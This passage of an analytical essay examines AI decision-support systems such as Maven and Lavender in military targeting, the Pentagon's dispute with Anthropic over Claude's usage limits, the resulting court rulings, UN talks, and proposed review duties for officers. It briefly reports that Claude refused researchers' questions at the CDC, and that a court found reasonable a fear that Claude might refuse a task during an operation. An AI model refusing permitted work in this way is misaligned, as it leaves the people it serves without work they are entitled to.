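The military case for Maven is stronger than its critics often acknowledge. An analyst who no longer spends the day collecting data can spend longer studying the target. A commander who sees the enemy, his own troops and nearby civilians on one map will probably make better decisions than one relying on memory of the last printout. Speed can also protect people. If a missile launcher will fire in ten minutes, software that gathers the intelligence in one minute leaves nine minutes for a decision, while an older process might leave none.

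CSIS goes further, claiming that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It offers no test of that claim, and its staffing figures raise doubts. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war.

If the two teams handled the same number of targets, the team of 20 spent about a hundredth as many working hours on each target as the cell in Iraq. The cell may have spent most of the extra hours fetching data. But if Cukor's estimate applied to the cell, it spent 3 per cent of its time on analysis, which equals the full-time work of 60 people. A team of 20 could do only a third of that analysis, even if Maven did all the fetching. This is a rough check, because Cukor was speaking loosely and about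 another team, but it suggests that the army used the saved time to employ fewer people.

The figures for Iran suggest that the military also used it to strike more targets. An official quoted in Manson's book credited computer vision with making targeting ten times faster, and CSIS describes the 1,000 targets of the first day as ten times what was possible before Maven. If both figures are right and the number of staff did not change, all of that gain went into extra strikes. The same official thought that language models had made targeting another five times faster, which could have allowed more time for each decision or smaller teams.

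RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* likewise considers the scale and pace of the strikes in Iran new, but not the use of AI in targeting, which armed forces had been introducing for nearly a decade. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, also promotes speed, saying that a system which cuts a "kill chain" from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete, according to Al-Monitor. A kill chain runs from finding a target to attacking it, so if the whole process takes seconds, nobody has time to deliberate. Cooper made the more careful claim that sifting data took seconds and leaders then still had to decide.

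These figures do not prove that officers in the war with Iran hurried. Many targets of the first day were probably fixed sites that analysts had known about for months. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and on what the government wants to destroy. The pace later fell to less than half that of the first day, presumably for reasons other than slower software, so officers may then have had more time for each target.

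Their orders would also have made a difference, as they did in Gaza. Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of War, spoke of "no stupid rules of engagement", according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*. The remark does not show what his officers' written orders contained, but it would not have encouraged them to use the time they had saved to reconsider their decisions. The Pentagon could settle the question from its records, as the IDF could with Lavender.

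### The dispute with Anthropic

The day before the war began, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, whose language model Claude was used in Maven. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

Both limits predated the dispute. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 and in July 2025 gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They prohibited only a few uses, including these two. The prohibitions were only written terms, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had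 no technical means of blocking prohibited uses.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic remove all the restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two.

#### What each side argued

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not be enough. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

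António Guterres objected to autonomous weapons on moral grounds. Amodei's objection was that Claude was not reliable enough at the time, so it would no longer apply if a later model proved reliable.

The department mainly argued that the president and his commanders should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but pointed out that other suppliers had never raised them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also complained that Anthropic had expected the military to telephone for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. This is a fair objection, because an officer under missile attack should not have to wait for a company's permission, and voters cannot remove Anthropic's board as they can a president.

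However, the exception applied only to the two prohibited uses, and in its order, the court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted to approve ordinary operations. Restricting use to "lawful" purposes is also a loose limit, because no treaty bans autonomous weapons and the department's Directive 3000.09 permits them.

#### A limit that left Maven alone

After the meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy and the second that the government needed it. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company could not agree "in good conscience".

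Trump's order on 27 February gave the military six months to phase out Claude. The war started the next morning, and American forces kept using Claude through Maven, according to reports cited by Responsible Statecraft. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* says they had reportedly also used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

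Anthropic's limits did not forbid this. Amodei had written on 26 February that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". When the department complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned one use of Claude, he confirmed that the company had no objection to it. If a person approved each strike in Iran, as Cooper says, the limit on autonomous weapons would not have prevented any of them.

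Anthropic thus made about the same distinction as the diplomats in Geneva, whose text does not cover software that only advises. But if a language model makes too many mistakes to choose targets alone, as Anthropic argued, those mistakes also matter when an officer approves its suggestions in a few seconds. A careful officer with enough time and some evidence of his own will catch many of them, but Anthropic could not know whether the officers using Claude had either, because it could not see their work.

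#### Two laws and two rulings

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the department was free to buy its AI from someone else.

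The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. The second law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority decided that it requires no hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority thought that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations, even though the company cannot alter the model after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges found the department's fear reasonable that people might die if Claude refused a task during an operation. They also found that the failed negotiations, rather than Anthropic's public criticism, had led to the designation.

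The government had some evidence for its fear, since Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to Judge Lin, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that, under the appeals court's reasoning, a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection might also count as a risk. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent.

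Neither ruling settles whether a language model should control a weapon. The California ruling blocks the broader ban, but the Washington one still lets the department exclude Anthropic from its contracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The legal writer Morse thinks the court will probably agree to the request (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

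On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply their technology for the Pentagon's classified networks. If one of their models replaces Claude in Maven, officers will still have to decide how far to trust its suggestions, whatever the contract allows.

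## The UN debate on military AI that advises rather than attacks

The text on autonomous weapons that governments drafted in Geneva does not cover systems like Lavender and Maven, because a person approves each strike. Since 2024 the UN has discussed such systems separately, under the heading "artificial intelligence in the military domain". The heading also covers cyber operations, logistics and surveillance, according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*.

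### The resolutions and the Geneva exchange

The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the first resolution, 79/239. The First Committee approved it in November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Only Russia and North Korea voted against. The General Assembly adopted it that December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the Dutch research institute HCSS. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage in the life of a military AI system, and asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons.

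António Guterres published the replies in June 2025 in the UN's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*. Thirty-one states and the European Union had replied by the deadline, including Israel but not the United States. States hoped that AI would show commanders more clearly where civilians are and help investigators find out how civilians died. They feared that it would leave less time for decisions and less room for compassion, and that people would trust it too much.

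Some states wanted binding rules, while others saw no need for new law yet. Some called for "meaningful human control", but others thought the phrase too vague or worried that it would hamper legitimate research. Guterres recommended that the Assembly set up "a dedicated and inclusive process" on the subject.

The Assembly arranged informal talks instead. In December 2025 it passed a second resolution, 80/58, which did little more than schedule a discussion. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Israel and the United States, whose targeting software had attracted the most attention, had neither opposed the 2024 text in committee nor abstained on it. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that their change of position had already appeared in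 the First Committee.

The talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first of their kind under UN auspices. The United States stayed away, although its Maven system was among the systems discussed. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement. They considered a binding ban on the use of AI in targeting, a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. They agreed on none of these, and Russia rejected anything binding, but most thought further consultations would be useful.

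Klare calls Maven an "automatic targeting system" and mentions decision-support systems separately, although in both cases a person gives the order to strike. If specialists use these terms differently, diplomats will find it hard to agree on rules.

When the First Committee returned to the subject in October 2026, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control, and Pakistan pointed out that armies were already using AI to identify targets. The United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

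#### Declarations outside the UN

Some governments have gone slightly further in political declarations that are not legally binding. In 2023 the United States launched one that asks states to train the people who approve the use of military AI, so that they understand its limits and can guard against automation bias. The UN resolutions contain no such specific commitment.

The Netherlands, South Korea and others also hold summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. The third, in Spain, produced a declaration, *Pathways to Action* (2026), in which governments recognised the need for a shared understanding of risks such as bias, miscalculation and loss of control. They also undertook to keep humans responsible, maintain clear chains of command and, where possible, share information about oversight. Only 35 of more than 80 participating countries endorsed the declaration, and the United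 States and China did not, according to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, which cites Reuters.

### "The algorithm did it"

On 24 November 2026, three days after the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons ended, Guterres told the Security Council that today's wars had become testing grounds for AI targeting. He said AI was increasing autonomy in every military function, from gathering information to selecting targets, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported. According to the UN, he had told the Council in December 2024 that algorithms had reportedly played a part in life-and-death decisions.

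In November he said that when civilians die or an army breaks the law, "the answer must never be 'the algorithm did it'," according to Yeni Şafak. He also called on technology companies to recognise that they may be legally responsible when their products contribute to violations. Frederick Humphries, a vice-president of Microsoft, spoke at the same meeting. Microsoft had cut off some services to an Israeli military unit the year before.

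Guterres's warning covers only one excuse an army might make. An army using a decision-support system is more likely to say that an officer approved the strike. That would be true of every Lavender strike that B. approved after 20 seconds, and it would sound like compliance with Guterres's demand for human control. The treaty he again asked the Council for would not help either, because it concerns autonomous weapons.

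Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, told the same meeting that human judgement is necessary in assessing every attack, even if a system can apply humanitarian law accurately. She added that the ICRC was not asking armies to stop using AI, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. Her claim about judgement is stronger than Guterres's slogan because it implies that an officer who merely signs off on a correct recommendation has not exercised the necessary judgement.

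### What states have agreed and what they have left out

Most states have voted for the principle that existing law governs decision-support systems. In the 2025 report, many also stressed that people must keep control and responsibility at all times. These principles are a useful starting point because a government that accepts them cannot claim that software falls outside the law of targeting. But the IDF and US Central Command also say that people make the final decisions, so the principles do not settle any of the disputes about Gaza or Iran.

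States have not agreed on what an officer must know before accepting a recommendation, how much time he needs, or what he must write down. They have set no limit on software that ranks people rather than tanks or radars. They have not asked one another to publish error rates, or even to say which systems they use. The 2025 report lists explainability and traceability among the principles that states considered, but negotiators later cut both words, among others, from the text on autonomous weapons.

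The report also attributes automation bias to "insufficiently trained human operators". Training probably helps, since cadets at West Point followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. But it cannot give an officer evidence he lacks, and it is not much use if he has been ordered to accept the software's list.

States have been more definite about nuclear weapons. On the day it adopted resolution 80/58, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command and communications systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. According to the UN report, some nuclear powers have nevertheless promised to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use these weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to advice. The report mentions no similar promise about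 ordinary air strikes.

### Duties for the people who use the advice

The ICRC sent Guterres preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems for his 2025 report. They cover human control, design, testing, legal review, limits on use, training, reviews after attacks, and accountability. The recommendations are based on the view that whoever plans, decides on or carries out an attack must determine whether it is lawful.

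The ICRC calls an officer who attacks solely because software recommended it a "human rubber stamp". To avoid this, the officer has to consider all the information reasonably available, not just the software's output. *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (Zhou and Greipl, 2024) also proposes constraints on how armies design and use these systems, so that people continue to make the legal determinations.

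The ICRC also points out that training data can lose their value once fighting begins, because the enemy changes its behaviour. Suppose that software flags people who often change phones, and that of every 100 people it flags, 90 are fighters and 10 are displaced civilians who borrow phones. If half the fighters learn about this and stop changing phones, while the civilians keep borrowing them, the software will flag 45 fighters and 10 civilians. Civilians will then make up about 18 per cent of those flagged, up from 10 per cent, although nobody has altered the software. A test from the first week of a war may therefore not show how accurate the software is in the tenth week.

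Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) write in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review from the University of Southern Denmark, that to exercise agency a person must be able to understand the system's functions and effects in the situation at hand, deliberate in time to act, and act in a way that secures responsibility. In their submission to Guterres, members of the same team asked states to record problematic practices as well as good ones. They also wanted armies, scholars and companies to develop operational standards from the bottom up.

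The Netherlands launched the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an expert body, in 2023. In its submission, the commission wrote that the parties to a conflict should always be able to show that they have done everything possible to enable their personnel to apply the law when relying on AI.

None of these submissions specifies a number of minutes or what a log should contain. The table shows one way to turn the general duties into a procedure for the apartment building where software has located the mortar spotter.

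| Question | General duty | At the building |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | A person who understands the system decides whether the attack is lawful | An analyst who has not seen the software's score gives an opinion, and the commander then decides |
| Against what? | All the information reasonably available | Live video, reports from nearby troops, and records of who lives there |
| In how much time? | Enough to understand and deliberate | Long enough to obtain at least one relevant fact that the software did not have |
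| With what record? | Enough for a later review to establish who was responsible | The analyst's first opinion, the evidence, the commander's reasons, and afterwards the actual number of deaths |

The rule on time would limit the pace of an air campaign to what its assessors could manage. It deliberately sets no fixed number of minutes, because an officer can waste whatever time is set. If each assessment took 20 minutes, covering the average of 342 targets a day in Iran would take 15 officers working eight-hour shifts, a number that a large air force can provide.

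The record should include rejections. Suppose tests show that the software is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 names. If reviewers reject only one name in 1,000, they have approved at least 99 wrong ones. An army could publish its rejection rate without revealing any targets, though it would need outside auditors to make the figure believable. A rate near zero would be hard to explain if the software is known to make mistakes, but a high rate would not prove that the reviewers were careful, because they might be rejecting names at random.

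### Three ways to attack the building

Suppose the software makes the earlier estimates for the apartment building: a 30 per cent chance that two residents are inside, a 20 per cent chance of a family of eight, and otherwise only the spotter. Engineers could connect the software directly to the guns. An officer could instead have five seconds to read "spotter, 80 per cent, 2.2 expected civilian deaths, strike recommended" and press a button. Or a commander could wait 20 minutes while an analyst watches the building and nearby troops report who has entered it.

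Suppose there are 100 buildings like this one, the officer with the button approves every recommendation, the independent assessment always shows who is inside, and the commander refuses to attack when the family is there.

| Arrangement | Attacks | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 100 | 220 |
| Five seconds' approval | 100 | 220 |
| Independent assessment | 80 | 60 |

The quick approvals don't change the outcome because they add no information. The independent assessment prevents 160 deaths because it relies on knowledge of the particular case instead of an average. However, the commander also spares 20 spotters, who can keep directing fire until they leave, and the mortars may kill soldiers during the 20 minutes of watching. In real fighting, the analyst would also sometimes be wrong. Unlike the officer with the button, though, the commander can weigh these risks against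 the lives of a family he knows is there.

### When a machine without judgement gives advice

The objection that machines lack judgement is a direct argument against connecting software to weapons, but it does not obviously apply to software that only advises. Maps and binoculars also lack judgement, and nobody thinks a commander who uses them has failed to exercise his own.

The comparison works for an estimate such as "a 20 per cent chance that eight people are inside", but less well for "strike recommended". That recommendation depends on somebody's earlier decision about how many deaths would be acceptable for a mortar spotter, which the officer isn't shown. If he presses the button, he adopts a judgement about "excessive" harm that he has not made and may not know about. Even the cadets in the simulated command centre, who could discuss the choice with their adviser, often changed their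 moral decisions when the adviser disagreed. A cautious army would have the software report facts and leave the judgement about proportionality to the officer.

Human legal advisers also recommend attacks, and commanders often follow their advice. But a commander can ask a lawyer why she thinks 2.2 expected deaths are acceptable, and she can change her mind when he tells her there is a water pump in the basement. If software could explain its recommendations and revise them sensibly in response to new facts, it would differ less from a human adviser. There would then be less objection to using it, provided the commander could still reject its recommendations.

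Even with an independent assessment, the commander is looking at this building because the software placed it at the top of a list. He may never consider striking the mortar itself or waiting for the spotter to come out. The Danish researchers warn that systems which recommend actions narrow their users' choices. The analyst therefore needs to ask what the software left out, as well as whether its proposal is correct.

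Purves and his colleagues argued that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. An officer who approves a strike can, but his reason is likely to be that the system recommended it. That reason has nothing to do with the targeted man or the family living below him. If the officer assesses the strike independently, he can give reasons that concern them.

### Whether a quick approval respects the victim

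The dignity argument depends on the claim that when an autonomous weapon kills someone, nobody has weighed whether that person should die. The argument seems to fail when an officer approves an attack on a particular man, because somebody has decided that this man should die.

Whether an officer's five-second approval fails the victim depends on what the victim is owed. If he is owed actual deliberation, the officer has not provided it. The man was killed for matching a profile, just as he would have been if the guns had fired automatically, so the approval made no moral difference to him. If he is owed only an arrangement in which some human being has a duty to consider him, the quick approval is better than automatic fire, because an officer had that duty even though he did not fulfil it.

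An army could satisfy the second view by appointing an officer to consider every death and then giving him no opportunity to do so. This would do very little for the victim, so it seems reasonable to add that the officer must have a real chance to deliberate, which means time, evidence and permission to refuse. The duties on decision-support systems would then protect dignity as well as accuracy.

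An independent assessment by the commander satisfies most of what the dignity argument requires. The commander can look at the spotter and decide to spare him. The commander might also kill the spotter after careful thought, and the argument requires no more than that in a lawful attack.

The way the man got onto the list is still a cause for unease. Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza on their resemblance to militants. Nadibaidze and colleagues include "systematic killing" among the ethical problems that decision-support systems raise. Some people will find it degrading to be scored this way, even if no attack follows. Intelligence services have always kept lists of suspects, though, and the objection seems to be as much about surveillance as about killing. It still applies when a careful officer makes the final decision, but it is not a reason to think that every attack he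 approves is wrong.

The dignity argument should not demand more of software than of other weapons. Gunners who shell a wood also know little about the people they kill, but they usually cannot find out more. The army of the officer with the button has the man's file and a drone overhead, so it could easily have looked at him, which makes failing to do so worse.

### Who answers for the strike

With a decision-support system, someone can always be named as responsible. Sparrow's original argument, that nobody could fairly be held responsible when an aircraft chose its own targets, therefore does not apply in the same form. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state that is party to a conflict is also responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations.

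But it is easier to name a responsible person than to blame that person fairly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system over which they had little control goes wrong. The damage to that person's reputation protects the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. The officer with five seconds fits this description. If the family dies, an inquiry will find his name beside the approval, although he could not have discovered that they were at home.

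Punishing a lieutenant would be worse in one respect than having nobody to blame, because the army could announce a result and might never ask who gave him only five seconds per target. At that pace, he would have to approve 720 targets an hour. A superior who demands this has in effect decided that nobody will check the targets, and should answer for what follows. Article 57 also places duties on those who plan attacks, so there is some legal basis for investigating the lieutenant's superiors.

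It would be fair to hold each person responsible for what they could control. Engineers would answer for honest testing, and the staff who set the threshold would answer for the errors they accepted. The commander who sets the pace would answer for making checks possible, and the reviewer for the checks he had time to make. The Global Commission similarly wants armies to design these systems so that responsibilities are assigned "explicitly and demonstrably". When many people are involved, each may still have done too little for a criminal conviction. Governments and courts have not solved the problem of organisations in which everyone controls a small part, but they have more experience with it than with machines that nobody controls.

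Responsibility is much clearer after an independent assessment, because the commander knew what he was doing and could have refused. If the analyst made an honest mistake that better evidence would not have prevented, nobody may deserve blame, as can happen with any other weapon. If the commander ignored her warning about the family, there will be a record of it.

### Objections to stricter duties

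Defenders of decision-support systems argue that good advice saves civilians. Software could alert a commander that a family has just come home, or detect from recent images that a military compound has become a school. The ICRC agrees, and recommends that armies fighting in cities consult public online sources about civilians. The law requires all feasible precautions, so a commander who has such software but does not use it might be breaking the law.

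This is a good argument for the software, but it supports using it to warn against attacks much more than using it to recommend them. If the software warns that there are children in the building, the commander can suspend the attack at once and check afterwards. A false warning delays him and may make him miss an opportunity, whereas a false recommendation to attack can kill a family. An army that wanted the humanitarian benefits could act quickly on warnings and require an independent assessment before acting on a recommendation to kill. Its enemies might learn to trigger false warnings, so it would need to check those too, but only after suspending the attack.

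Commanders could also lose useful information if the rules were too strict. A ban on any AI in targeting, an option participants raised in June, would presumably forbid the software that recognises the school. The voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions involved in killing people has the same problem if read literally. A compulsory 20-minute delay could be deadly for soldiers under mortar fire. In its submission, Argentina warned against general or premature rules that would limit legitimate defensive technology.

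Both dangers are real, and they are reasons to regulate reliance on advice rather than access to it. A commander could look at anything the software produced, but could not attack on that basis alone. The same rule would apply to a spreadsheet or an informer, so it would not need to define artificial intelligence. In an emergency, the commander could act on less evidence if waiting would endanger his troops, and would record why. Armies would be tempted to call everything an emergency, but they would find it hard to justify that description for an attack on a junior fighter asleep at home with his family.

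Some people reply that critics have an idealised picture of how officers chose targets before AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms office but had the wrong location for it. The databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. People had prepared, reviewed and approved the target without any learning software, and most of them had looked only at a file, not at the building.

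The example shows that human approval can be as empty as the button, and that the duties should also apply to lists that people compile. Software still matters, because it affects how often mistakes are repeated. A careless review does limited damage when an army finds only a few dozen targets a year, but software like the Gospel repeats its mistakes far more often. The process may also involve fewer people. A large targeting cell has many analysts who might question a target, and one intelligence officer did have doubts about the target in Belgrade. A small team with better software may have nobody assigned to check for such problems.

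In June 2026 the ICRC raised a related concern, that AI can shorten the time for verifying targets and assessing proportionality, and that it increases the distance between operators and the effects of their decisions, "both physically and conceptually", according to EIN Presswire's *The operational and humanitarian consequences of disregard for the rules of war*. Bureaucracies have long created such distance. A rule requiring someone to look at the building before each attack, and at the bodies afterwards, would reduce that distance whether a person or a program had drawn up the list of targets.
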